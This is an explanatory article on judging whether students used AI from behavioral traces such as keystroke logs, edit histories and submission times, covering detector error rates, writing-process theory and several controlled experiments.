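# Detecting AI assistance from behavioral traces

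## Finished work and the traces left by making it

Behavioral-trace detection means examining how someone produced an essay, a computer program or a set of test answers to try to determine whether they used AI. A behavioral trace is a record of the work being done, such as the keys a writer pressed and when, the saved versions of a document, or the time a student submitted an answer. Schools, testing companies and programming sites have held such records for years, often for other purposes. Interest in them as evidence grew once chatbots such as ChatGPT could produce finished work that reads like a person's own.

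Before chatbots, an examiner who suspected copying could look for the original. Plagiarism software automated the search by comparing an essay with web pages, publications and earlier submissions. Hao (2026) points out in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that an AI-written essay usually has no close match in any database. (Hao works at ETS, a testing organization that develops its own detectors.) This change affects most ordinary coursework. For *Making AI work for students* (2026), the Office for Students, England's higher-education regulator, and the sector body Advance HE gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, the research concluded that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement, sometimes in minutes.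 This conclusion rests on participants' judgment rather than measurement, but few of them seem to doubt it.

Text detectors, which estimate from wording alone whether AI wrote a passage, are the obvious substitute for the plagiarism search. The best are now quite good at the task they were designed for. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. On 495 passages that people had written before 2022, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms, and Originality.ai raised 19, mostly on fiction. When three leading AI models wrote from a plain request, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. When each model first read five passages by an author and then imitated the style, the detectors missed 30, 32 and 53 of 297. The human authors were established writers and the passages ran to about 500 words, so the figures may not carry over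 to students or to short answers. The business school Chicago Booth reports that in an earlier test all three products lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. Detectors also differ widely in their false alarm rates, which in *Style as a Confound* (2026) ranged from under 1% with some detectors to nearly 100% with others on one set of human-written academic texts.

Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, an accuser still doesn't know what the AI did. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts and had an AI model either improve the prose of each one or write a new abstract from the article. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and most of the newly written ones. Pangram also flagged 64 to 80% of the abstracts the model had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%.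 The polishing prompt allowed real rewriting, not just grammar correction, but a researcher who had all the ideas could still receive the same verdict as one who had none. When the AI texts were run through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to escape detection, more than 96% went unflagged. A detector's score can also be ambiguous. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that "98% AI-generated" might mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI writing.

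Results like these have led to different conclusions. A committee at Boise State University, in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), advised against adopting text detectors at all. Hao thinks a ban would be an overreaction and wants other evidence considered alongside the detector's output. Karr and colleagues, who are much more critical of detectors, also ask for drafting history before anyone imposes a sanction. These requests for more evidence help explain the appeal of behavioral traces, but whether the traces deserve trust depends heavily on which record one has.

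### Four kinds of trace

A keystroke log is a time-stamped list of every key press and release. The log is held by whoever runs the typing software, such as a testing company, the maker of a writing platform, or a university that licenses one. Logs are very detailed, and many also include cursor movements. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines 869 editing sessions in which specialists revised short abstracts. The sessions contain 236,033 edits, or about 270 each. Analysts mostly reduce such a log to a few quantities. The inter-keystroke interval is the time between one key press and the next. A burst is text written without a long pause, with two seconds as the usual cut-off.

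An edit history consists of saved versions of a document or program, or the changes between them. The company that hosts the document usually stores this history, and the author can often open it and show it to someone else. For code, the history may be in the shared repository where programmers save their changes. An edit history is coarser than a keystroke log, but it can still show that text wasn't typed. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) uses snapshots of programmers' editors taken every 15 to 45 seconds. A writer who presses a key every 144 milliseconds, a typical pace in the paper's data on essay and story writing, adds roughly 200 characters in half a minute. If 2,000 characters appear between two snapshots half a minute apart, the writer did not type them, though the snapshots don't record where they came from.

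Submission times are the easiest record to get and the least detailed. A course website, a testing platform or a programming site that checks solutions automatically will normally store when a person opened a task, when each attempt arrived and whether it was correct, so nobody has to install anything. The record omits what the person did between opening the task and submitting it, so the main evidence is whether the time taken was plausible for that person and a task of that difficulty.

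Consistency of skill across settings is a looser kind of trace, because it comes from comparing pieces of work and doesn't show how anyone made them. The institution has the records needed for the comparison, such as marks, in-class essays, supervised exams and contest ratings. Hao recommends that teachers combine take-home assignments with supervised writing and compare the two. A student who writes superbly at home and poorly in exams gives a teacher reason to ask questions, but nerves, time pressure or help from a friend can produce the same gap.

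### Five ways to use AI on one essay

The contents of these records also depend on how a person used the AI. Suppose a student has to write 1,000 words, about 6,000 characters, on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its center. The university's writing platform logs every keystroke and saves versions as the student works. The student could use a chatbot in at least five ways, which can be ordered from most to least reliance on it.

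A student who pastes copies the chatbot's essay into the platform, changes a few words and submits. The log shows one insertion of thousands of characters followed by a few small edits, and the submission may come within minutes of the first visit. Almost no ordinary typing looks like this. In 1,331 keystroke records of programming work from 2019, before chatbots, Davalos and Zhang found that the median burst was 6 characters long and that only 0.2% of the records contained any single insertion above 100 characters. But innocent behavior can leave the same trace, and they list drafting in another editor, dictation, resuming work done offline and pasting in an instructor's template.

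In transcription, the student types out the chatbot's essay word for word from a second screen, so every character has a matching key press. At 144 milliseconds a key, the typing alone takes about a quarter of an hour, and the version history fills up gradually, as it would for an honest writer. The remaining clue is the typing rhythm. Davalos and Zhang summarize earlier experiments in which people who transcribed essays typed in long unbroken bursts, paused briefly and revised little, presumably because they had nothing to work out. Pasting and transcription are both forms of delegation, in which the AI produces nearly all of the work and the person makes only light edits.

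A student who paraphrases reads a paragraph of the AI text and retypes it in different words. The student has to stop to read, choose phrasing and correct it, so the log would contain pauses and deletions much like those of someone composing. The argument, the order of the points and the examples still come from the chatbot.

A student who collaborates with an AI writes much of the essay and accepts suggestions in small pieces, such as a sentence to finish a paragraph or a smoother transition. If the suggestions come from a tool inside the platform, the log contains short insertions among the student's own typing. These may not stand out. In the co-writing sessions that Davalos and Zhang studied, AI insertions averaged 68 characters and the writers' own bursts averaged 36, but the two ranges overlapped. A student who reads the suggestions in another window and types them in would leave no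 insertions.

The smallest degree of assistance is taking only an idea. For example, a student asks a chatbot for arguments against congestion charges, likes the one about night-shift workers, closes the window and writes the essay. The log shows a person composing an essay, because the student did compose it. The saved versions and submission time would not differ either, and a later supervised essay might well be just as good.

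Students use AI in most of these ways. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK. For assessed work, 12% had at some time put AI text in directly, 25% had edited AI text before including it, and 40% had taken research ideas from an AI assistant. Overall, 94% had used AI for assessed work in some way, often with permission. The survey did not ask about retyping. If people answered honestly, the uses that would leave the clearest marks in a log are much rarer than those that would leave none.

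### Counting the errors

Any method that sorts work into "assisted" and "genuine" makes two kinds of mistake, which researchers summarize in several easily confused ways. In a hypothetical set of 100 essays, 20 are AI-assisted and a detection method flags 24.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Genuine | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of genuine work that the method wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of assisted work that it fails to flag, 4 of 20, or 20%. The base rate is the share of all submissions that are assisted, which is 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are assisted, 16 of 24, or 67%. This last number matters most to a student facing an accusation. A third of the flagged students in this class did nothing wrong, so a 10%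 false-positive rate does not mean that a flag is 90% certain to be right.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (also called positive predictive value) and recall, the share of assisted cases that the method catches. A harmonic mean is an average that stays low if either value is low. With precision of 67% and recall of 80%, F1 is 0.73. Precision depends on the base rate, so F1 does too. If only 10 of the 100 essays were assisted, the same method would catch 8 and wrongly flag 9, and F1 would fall to 0.59. On a test set that is half assisted and half genuine, a common design, F1 would be 0.84. Davalos and Zhang, whose own F1 scores are very high, warn against reading them as predictive value in a real class.

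Most methods give each essay a score and flag those above some cut-off. AUC does not depend on the base rate because it uses the scores rather than the flags. It is the chance that a random assisted essay scores higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of 100 essays. The officers reached an AUC of 0.70, with a commercial detector's verdict standing in for the truth. However, AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including many that no university would tolerate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first set a cap on false positives, such as 0.5%, and compare methods under that cap.

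Outside the laboratory, false positives are easier to measure than misses. Isley and colleagues estimated false positives by running detectors on applications from before ChatGPT, when practically every essay was genuine; GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram 0.3%. They could not measure misses because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI without being caught. Before calculating either rate, evaluators also have to decide which levels of AI use count as assistance. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 64% of the older polished abstracts, which is a 64% false positive rate if the rules allow polishing and a 36% miss rate if they forbid it.

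### Who typed, and who composed

Arguments about typing evidence often confuse three questions: whether a human was typing, whether it was a particular person, and whether that person composed the work. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) says that recent proposals make a category error by confusing whether someone was typing with where the words came from.

Whether a human typed an essay, whether it was the right person, and whether that person composed it can have different answers in familiar situations. A student who transcribes a chatbot's essay is human and the right person, but did not compose the essay. If a friend logs in and writes the essay unaided, a human typed and composed it, but that human was not the student. Someone who dictates because of an injured hand composes every word but types hardly any.

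Each question also needs its own evidence. The presence of irregularly spaced key presses may be enough to establish that someone was typing. Establishing who was typing requires earlier samples from the same person, and Hao cites work at ETS in which typing patterns served as a reliable biometric for recognizing repeat test-takers. A successful identity check does not rule out transcription, since people presumably keep many of their typing habits when they copy. Evidence about composition has to come from the effects of thinking on typing, such as where the writer pauses and how much they go back to change. Submission times and comparisons of skill are less direct evidence about composition. They can make it implausible that a person did the work alone, but they do not show whether a chatbot or a friend helped.

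## What typing rhythm can reveal in theory

The idea that thinking affects typing comes from research on writing. In 1980 the psychologist John Hayes and the rhetoric scholar Linda Flower published a model of how adults write, which later researchers have mostly either used or disputed. In its usual form, a writer plans (sets goals, gathers ideas and orders them), translates (turns the ideas into sentences) and revises. Writers may do all three within one sentence rather than in sequence, so the log of a composed essay should show interruptions from beginning to end.

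Each activity should also look different in a keystroke log. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) gathers typical figures from earlier studies. Planning pauses last roughly one to five seconds and cluster where a new stretch of text begins. Translating produces bursts of typing about a clause long, with 100 to 200 milliseconds between keys. When writers revise, the log shows runs of backspaces followed by new wording, or the cursor jumping to an earlier passage.

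Copying demands less of a typist than composing because the typist doesn't have to decide what to write. Salthouse (1985) described copying as four steps: the typist reads a chunk of text short enough to remember, breaks it into letters, converts the letters into finger movements and makes the movements. The steps overlap, so a skilled copyist reads the next words while still typing the previous ones. Salthouse thought that when people compose, their preparation might extend over paragraphs or whole pages.

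His measurements support the view that meaning matters little to a copyist. The median interval between keys was 174 milliseconds when 29 touch typists copied a prose passage and 178 when they copied unconnected words. John (1993), in *A Quantitative Model of Expert Transcription Typing*, cites Salthouse's later finding that typists' understanding of the material is unrelated to their skill. Her computer model of copy typing has no step for comprehension, yet it predicted an average interval of 195 milliseconds for a 60-word-a-minute typist, compared with 177 measured in typists of about that speed.

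The theory predicts that a student composing the 1,000-word essay on charging drivers will pause before a new argument, write a clause or two, delete half of it and sometimes go back to an earlier paragraph. It also fits the long bursts and light revision of people who transcribe, whose deletions should mostly be single wrong letters. The number of deletions is a weak clue by itself because error rates among Salthouse's typists ranged from 0.1% to 4.2%, which would mean 6 to about 250 errors in 6,000 characters. The size and position of the deletions should be more informative.

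Hayes later changed the model in ways that make it harder to use for interpreting keystroke logs. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), he removed planning and revising as separate processes, because writing down a plan or replacing a sentence involves proposing something, putting it into words and typing it, as all writing does. If he is right, a long pause or a run of backspaces does not mark one distinct mental activity. He also added transcription, which he had previously assumed adults did automatically. He changed his mind after the experiments in Hayes and Chenoweth (2006), *Is Working Memory Involved in the Transcribing and Editing of Texts?*, in which adults copied more slowly when the task left them less verbal working memory, the short-term store for words. Copying therefore takes some mental effort, and a copyist's rhythm need not be perfectly even.

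Some writers plan before they start and others plan as they go, and the 1980 model included a "monitor" to allow for this difference. A student who has already worked out an argument on paper or on a walk may type it in fluent bursts. In theory, the keystroke log could then look much like a log of copying, although every idea and sentence in the essay is the student's own.

### What counts as a pause

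Researchers have no agreed threshold for separating thinking pauses from other gaps, as Hall, Baaijen and Galbraith (2022) point out in *Constructing theoretically informed measures of pause duration in experimentally manipulated writing*. The two-second cut-off for bursts is a cautious choice, and a single longer pause may only mean that something distracted the writer.

Two programs with the same pause threshold can detect different pauses in the same keystroke log. The gap between two typed words consists of the intervals before and after the space bar. Suppose a writer waits 1.2 seconds before pressing the space bar and 1.1 seconds after. With a two-second threshold, a program that treats the intervals separately detects no pause, while one that adds them detects a pause of 2.3 seconds and ends the burst there. Researchers often do not specify which method they used.

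A fixed threshold also discards shorter hesitations that may matter. Hall and colleagues logged 32 university students writing argumentative texts and fitted mixture models, which treat one spread of values as several overlapping groups. They concluded that gaps between words fall into three groups, which they attribute to finding a word, planning a phrase and reflecting more broadly. They recommend estimating these groups for each writer instead of using one threshold for everyone. That seems sensible for research, but an examiner would need enough text from each student to do this.

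The same pauses can also mean different things depending on how the writer prepared. Hall and colleagues recount an experiment in which undergraduates prepared for an essay either by making an outline or by writing one sentence that summed up their view. Longer pauses and shorter bursts went with better essays among students who wrote the single sentence, but had no relation to quality among those who made an outline. A log that starts with the first key press of the essay would not include either kind of preparation.

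Recognizing even the broad phases of writing from a log is difficult. In *Phase to Phase*, Conijn, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tried to detect automatically when writers switch from mainly drafting to mainly revising. Using 168 hand-annotated logs, their method picked exactly the same moment as the annotators in 31% of cases and came within 60 seconds in 49%. The most useful clues were how much of the final text existed, how much remained to be typed and where the cursor was; pause timing was not among them. The study did not examine cheating, and finding one moment in a session is a different task from judging a whole essay, but the results suggest that pauses are less closely linked to mental activity than the model's labels imply.

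### Measuring how uneven the typing is

One simple way to summarize typing rhythm is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the inter-keystroke intervals divided by their mean. Take two short sequences of intervals, in milliseconds:

- 120, 150, 110, 2400, 130
- 120, 150, 110, 140, 130

The first sequence has a mean of 582 and a standard deviation of about 909, so its coefficient of variation is about 1.56. The second has a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of about 14, which gives 0.11. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 2,400 pause, without which the first sequence would have a coefficient of about 0.12.

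The measure is useful for spotting simple automated input. A script that presses a key every 100 milliseconds has a coefficient of zero, and one that picks delays at random between 80 and 120 milliseconds has a coefficient of about 0.12. People type less regularly than that over any substantial length of text. In Salthouse's experiment, the middle half of the intervals for copied prose ran from 142 to 222 milliseconds. A normal distribution with that spread would have a coefficient of about 0.34, and a few long gaps would push it higher. A coefficient near 0.1 is therefore good evidence that nobody was typing if the log covers a thousand words, but not if it covers only five key presses.

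A high coefficient is much weaker evidence of who composed the text. Suppose a copyist types steadily at 130 milliseconds a key and stops for 2.4 seconds once every hundred keys. The coefficient is about 1.48, almost the same as in the first sequence above. The copyist might have stopped to find the place in the chatbot's essay, or to take a break. Salthouse's typists could type about 13 more characters on average after the text disappeared from the screen, so a student who has to look down at the keyboard and then across at a second screen may stop every few words. The coefficient also ignores the order of the intervals, so a program that inserts long pauses at random would pass a test based on it, and forgers have more refined methods.

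### Linking pauses to the content

A better test of composition would check whether longer pauses come before harder parts of the text. Condrey proposes the Cognitive Load Correlation for this purpose. It is the Spearman rank correlation between the difficulty of each piece of a text and the length of the pause just before it. The correlation measures how closely the ranking by difficulty matches the ranking by pause length, from −1 for exact reversal through 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement.

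The table gives invented pauses before five passages, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Difficulty rank | Pause when composing (ms) | Pause when copying (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 180 |
| 3 | 900 | 220 |
| 4 | 700 | 170 |
| 5 (hardest) | 2,600 | 210 |

The correlation is 0.8 for the composer and 0.1 for the copyist. If the composer typed at half the speed, doubling every pause, it would still be 0.8, so typing slowly does not in itself lower the correlation. Shuffling the composer's pauses would leave the coefficient of variation unchanged but would, on average, reduce the correlation to zero.

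Real correlations are weaker because many things besides difficulty affect pauses. Condrey suggests defining difficulty as surprisal (how unexpected a word is given the words just before it) or as the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, but neither necessarily matches what a given writer finds hard. A nurse writing about night shifts might type the medical terms without hesitation and then stall before an ordinary "however" because she has not decided what comes next. Such pauses would lower the correlation for a genuine writer.

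Condrey reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. By his estimate, the two averages lie 1.82 standard deviations apart, which is a large effect for behavioral research. Condrey works at Writerslogic, a company that works on authorship verification, so he has an interest in such a measure succeeding. He also wrote *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*.

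The composing and copying figures come from different people doing different tasks. Condrey takes the composing range from ScholaWrite, which records 10 people's scholarly writing, and KLiCKe, a collection of essays by 4,971 students. The copying figure comes from a large set of typing tests, with about 168,000 participants, and from a smaller source. The gap may therefore partly reflect differences in the participants, software or material. For example, if the copied texts varied less in difficulty than the essays, that alone would probably lower the correlation for copying. Condrey says that a study in which the same people both compose and copy would strengthen the case, and puts it first on his list of future work.

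He also reports an AUC of 0.83 for the KLiCKe writers, but it comes from a model with seven features, one of which is a stand-in for the Cognitive Load Correlation. The two most important features were the entropy of the intervals (roughly, how widely they spread) and the tendency of one interval to resemble the next. The model had to separate genuine essays from four kinds of attack: plain copy-paste, statistical mimicry, reverse-engineered timing and expert forgery. None of these is a student retyping a chatbot's essay by hand, so the 0.83 is weak evidence about whether typing rhythm can reveal transcription.

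Condrey argues that a copyist would struggle to fake the right pattern, partly because the intervals between keystrokes vary with how predictable each letter is, in ways typists do not consciously control. However, the evidence for this letter-level effect comes from about 350 people copying English text. Copyists evidently produce that part of the pattern without trying, which may be one reason to expect a small positive correlation in copying. His argument is stronger for the longer pauses at the start of clauses and sentences, which a copyist has less reason to make. Condrey also warns that people writing in a second language may slow down at difficult words even when they copy, which would raise their correlation.

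### A ceiling on detection

The overlap between genuine and copied traces limits how well any test can tell them apart. Let p(x) be the probability that a genuine writer produces trace x, and q(x) the probability that a copyist does. A test flags some set of traces. Its false-positive rate F is the sum of p(x) over that set, and its detection rate D, the share of copied essays it catches, is the sum of q(x) over the same set. So D − F is the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the flagged traces.

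Flagging a trace raises this sum only if copyists produce that trace more often than genuine writers do. The sum is therefore largest when the test flags exactly the traces for which q(x) is greater than p(x). Statisticians call this largest possible value the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if copyists and genuine writers produce each trace equally often, and 1 if their traces never overlap. It follows that, for every test,

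D ≤ F + total variation distance.

Suppose that logs fall into three groups, with few, some or many long pauses. The shares are 10%, 30% and 60% for genuine essays, and 50%, 30% and 20% for copied ones. A test that flags the essays with few long pauses flags 50% of the copied essays and 10% of the genuine ones, a gap of 40 points. Flagging the middle group as well would raise both rates by 30 points and leave the gap unchanged. No rule using these groups can produce a gap larger than 40 points, so the total variation distance is 0.4.

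If the correlations for genuine writers and copyists each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, Condrey's effect size of 1.82 standard deviations gives a total variation distance of about 0.64. A test reaches this gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate only with the cut-off halfway between the two averages, where it catches 82% of copying and wrongly flags 18% of genuine writers.

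At a false-positive rate of 1%, the general limit would allow a detection rate of up to 65%, but the best test under this model catches only about 31% of copyists. The cut-off has to lie 2.33 standard deviations from the genuine average so that only 1% of genuine writers fall beyond it. The copyists' average is only 1.82 standard deviations from the genuine average, so most copyists don't reach the cut-off. To catch 95% of them, their average would have to lie 1.64 standard deviations beyond the cut-off, which requires an effect size of about 3.97. The table shows how the detection rate depends on the effect size under the same assumptions. An effect size of 1.35 corresponds to an AUC of 0.83.

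| Effect size | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 38% | 16% | 11% |
| 1.82 | 57% | 31% | 22% |
| 3.97 | 99% | 95% | 92% |

If 50 of 1,000 essays were transcribed, a test with an effect size of 1.82 and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 15 of the transcribed essays and 9 or 10 of the genuine ones.

The 31% is only a rough estimate. Condrey gives unequal standard deviations, 0.12 for composing and 0.08 for copying. With those spreads, if copyists average 0.15, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 16% of them if genuine writers average 0.35, and about 60% if genuine writers average 0.45. The real distributions may not be normal either. If a few genuine writers plan everything before they type, the cut-off would have to be stricter to avoid flagging them.

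More text helps only up to a point. Condrey calculates that for documents above 1,500 words, a statistical test has more than a 99% chance of detecting a difference of this size. That would hold if the thousands of key presses were independent pieces of evidence, but each document produces only one Cognitive Load Correlation. With 1,500 words, random error in that correlation would be only about 0.03, far smaller than the spread of 0.12 that Condrey reports among composers. Most of the spread must come from differences between writers or sessions, which a longer essay would not remove.

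Several essays from the same student could reveal more than one. If their errors were independent, about five essays would raise the effect size from 1.82 to 3.97. They probably are not, because a student who drafts on paper is likely to do so every time and so look like a copyist in each essay. Comparing the essays with an earlier supervised sample from the same student might deal with this, and Condrey recommends a personal baseline. Combining timing with deletions and cursor movements can also raise the ceiling, while storing coarser timing data can lower it but not raise it.

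### Thinking hard with an AI's help

The ceiling on detection falls as assisted and genuine traces become more alike, and timing evidence is weakest when the person thinks hard while using the AI. A student who paraphrases AI text pauses and deletes much like someone composing, and probably in similar places. Ideas that are hard to explain take longer to understand and rephrase, so the longest pauses should come before the hardest passages, as in composing. Condrey's figures do not cover paraphrase, but the theory gives no reason to expect its Cognitive Load Correlation to be near zero.

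If the total variation distance between paraphrased and composed traces were 0.1, no test with a 1% false-positive rate could catch more than 11% of paraphrased essays. For a student who takes only an idea from a chatbot, the distance is probably close to zero, so a test would flag that student about as often as one who didn't use a chatbot. Only experiments can measure the actual distance for paraphrase.

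Students often have to read a passage and put its point in their own words, which involves much the same typing as paraphrasing a chatbot. Of the 168 logs that Conijn and colleagues used, 80 came from source-based writing and 88 from simplifying an existing text. A detector trained only on essays written without sources could easily mistake this kind of work for AI use.

If paraphrasing leaves a trace, it may show more in the order of the work than in its rhythm. Someone paraphrasing a finished text can go straight from the first paragraph to the last, while people who are composing often go back to insert or change something. In the experiment that Hall and colleagues describe, people who wrote less linearly tended to write better essays and to report a greater gain in their understanding of the topic. But some people write straight through, especially from an outline, and a student who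 knew about this clue could move around the text on purpose.

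## Controlled experiments on composing, copying and paraphrasing

In a controlled experiment, researchers tell people how to produce each text, so they know which logs come from composing, copying or paraphrasing. They then train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, and count its mistakes on logs that were not used in training. Most of the experiments concern copying, where the theory predicts the clearest difference.

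### Copying a finished essay

The highest accuracy comes from Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write argumentative essays in 30 minutes on questions adapted from a retired American college entrance exam. From 4,992 essays they picked 500 with high marks, averaging about 365 words, and paid other workers to retype them word for word with the original displayed beside the typing box. They used these good human essays as a stand-in for chatbot text, which seems reasonable because a copyist's rhythm should depend little on who wrote the source.

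For each of the 1,000 logs, they calculated 65 measures of speed, pauses, bursts and revision. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the logs. It labeled 297 of the remaining 300 correctly (99%). Three other kinds of classifier scored 96 to 98%. The averages below are for some of the measures that helped the random forest most.

| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
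|---|---|---|
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of everything typed | 82% | 95% |
| Length of a pause (counting those over 0.2 seconds) | 1.6 s | 0.75 s |
| Pauses within words | 409 | 765 |
| Pauses of two seconds or more | 79 | 67 |

Most of this fits the theory. Composers went back to add and delete, while copyists typed little beyond the text they submitted. But copyists stopped for two seconds or more nearly as often as composers did, so long pauses alone would have been a poor way to tell them apart. Copyists also paused within words almost twice as often. Crossley and colleagues think this is because a copyist can hold only so much text in working memory and may reach the end of it in the middle of a word.

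The paper is inconsistent about the three errors. In the text, two genuine essays were labeled as copied and one copied essay was labeled as genuine, while the table has the reverse. The text is probably right, because the test set should contain 150 essays of each kind, and the table adds up that way only if its rows and columns are swapped. Two false positives in 150 is 1.3%, but with so few essays the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 5%.

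The two genuine writers whom the classifier flagged had inserted almost nothing into their earlier text, and one had deleted nothing. Their essays had no spelling or grammar errors. Crossley and colleagues suggest that these workers may have used GPT-3, which was already available, or that they planned well and wrote fluently. If they planned well, they fit the theory's prediction that a typing test will mistake some honest writers for copyists.

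The composers and copyists were different people, recruited at different times under different entry requirements, and some copyists may not have taken much care. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 308 inserted characters against 11, but they could account for part of the 99% accuracy. All the genuine essays were good, so the false-positive rate for weaker writers is unknown. An earlier experiment from 2019, which Crossley and colleagues summarize, reached only 78% accuracy. Its 36 participants copied one short fable and wrote short emails, and each text was about a third as long as the essays, so the classifier had less data.

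### New writers, new topics and real AI text

A school would need a detector that works on students and subjects not in its training data. Rajesh Kumar, a computer scientist at Bucknell University, has co-written three studies that test this with text from ChatGPT.

In the earliest of these experiments, *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kundu, Mehta and colleagues asked 40 students, mostly in science and engineering, to answer four questions unaided. Some questions called for opinions and others for facts, such as how to separate sand from salt. In a second session, the students answered with the help of ChatGPT and the internet. To distinguish assisted from unaided typing, the researchers adapted TypeNet, a neural network that others had built to recognize individual typists. It was right 82% of the time on new typing from people in its training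 data, but only 64 to 67% of the time on typing from other people, where guessing would give 50%. The network seems to have learned much more about how particular people type than about what assisted typing has in common.

Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, extended this work to four datasets.

| Dataset | People | Genuine typing | "Assisted" typing |
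|---|---|---|---|
| Stony Brook | 196 | Restaurant reviews and opinion essays | Retyping their own earlier text |
| Buffalo | 157 | Opinions, picture descriptions, emails | Copying a speech by Steve Jobs |
| Transcribed | 34 | Opinion and fact questions | Copying ChatGPT's answers |
| Paraphrased | 90 | Two questions about language models | Rewording a chatbot's answers |

The Stony Brook and Buffalo datasets, from 2014 and 2016, contain no AI text. Researchers made them for other purposes, and Mehta and colleagues treat the copying in them as a substitute for AI assistance.

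The researchers compared TypeNet with two gradient-boosting programs, LightGBM and CatBoost, which build many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For these programs, they cut the logs into windows of 1,000 keystrokes that overlapped by 300, so the 1,000-word essay on charging drivers would yield about eight windows. They calculated how long the typist held common keys and how long common pairs of keys took, along with counts such as backspaces per sentence. The boosting programs also received measures of the text itself, including nouns per sentence, named people and places, and spelling mistakes, so their results don't depend on behavior alone.

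TypeNet took the raw sequence of key presses and releases as input, at most 500 at a time. It classified pairs of sequences as the same kind of typing or different kinds, so using it on a student would require a comparison sample of known origin. Labeling a single window is a different task, so the two methods' scores are only roughly comparable.

The table gives the main results. Of the boosting models, it includes only LightGBM because CatBoost's scores were similar. FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates as printed in the paper.

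| Test | Boosting F1 | TypeNet F1 | Boosting FAR / FRR | Boosting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen writers, four datasets pooled | 97% | 69% | 3.4% / 2.3% | 94 points |
| Unseen topics, Stony Brook | 80–82% | 67–76% | 22–27% / 13–15% | 60–65 points |
| Transcribed dataset | 91% | 82% | 4.0% / 12.2% | 84 points |
| Paraphrased dataset | 76% | 87% | 15.9% / 26.3% | 58 points |
| Trained on the two older datasets, tested on the two with AI text | 72% | 71% | 94.9% / 1.0% | 4 points |

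The paper uses these two error rates inconsistently. In the section on metrics, the false acceptance rate is the share of assisted text that passes as genuine (the miss rate), and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine writing that the detector flags (the false-positive rate). The paper swaps these meanings in the section on forged keystroke logs, where the false rejection rate is the share of assisted text that passes as genuine. The swap doesn't affect the last column of the table, which is 100% minus both errors and so equals the detection rate minus the false-positive rate under either definition.

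The definition matters most for the bottom row. Under the definition in the metrics section, boosting missed 94.9% of the AI-assisted text and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the genuine writing. Under the swapped definition, these two rates are reversed.

The F1 scores support the swapped definition. Mehta and colleagues say they calculate F1 for finding assisted text. Under the metrics-section definition, the keystroke detector would find only 5.1% of that text, so its F1 could not exceed about 10%, yet the paper reports 72%. For a language model asked to judge finished text, the paper reports a false acceptance rate of 97.3% and an F1 of 5.3%, which fit the metrics-section definition. The tables for the text and keystroke methods therefore seem to follow different conventions. The metrics-section definition can hold for the keystroke results only if the group calculated F1 there for finding genuine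 writing.

Under either definition, boosting put nearly everything into one class and did barely better than guessing. Its F1 of 72% is misleading. If 55% of the windows were assisted, as the reported rates imply under the swapped definition, flagging every window would give an F1 of about 71%. TypeNet had almost the same F1 as boosting in this test, but a gap of 32 points.

The contents of the older datasets help explain the failure. Everyone in the Buffalo study copied the same speech, so a program that counts nouns and names could learn to recognize the speech instead of copying. Boosting reached an F1 of 99% on Buffalo alone, 91% on transcribed ChatGPT answers, 86% on Stony Brook and 76% on paraphrase. Since the score for the pooled datasets is 97%, most of the pooled windows probably came from Buffalo. The 97% shows that boosting can cope with unfamiliar typists, but it may be a poor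 guide to how well boosting works on unfamiliar typists who are using AI.

On the Stony Brook data, boosting reached an F1 of 79 to 82% when trained and tested on the same topic, and did about as well on unseen topics. But the "assisted" participants were retyping their own words, as honest students do when they type up a handwritten draft, so a detector that succeeds on this dataset would flag those students.

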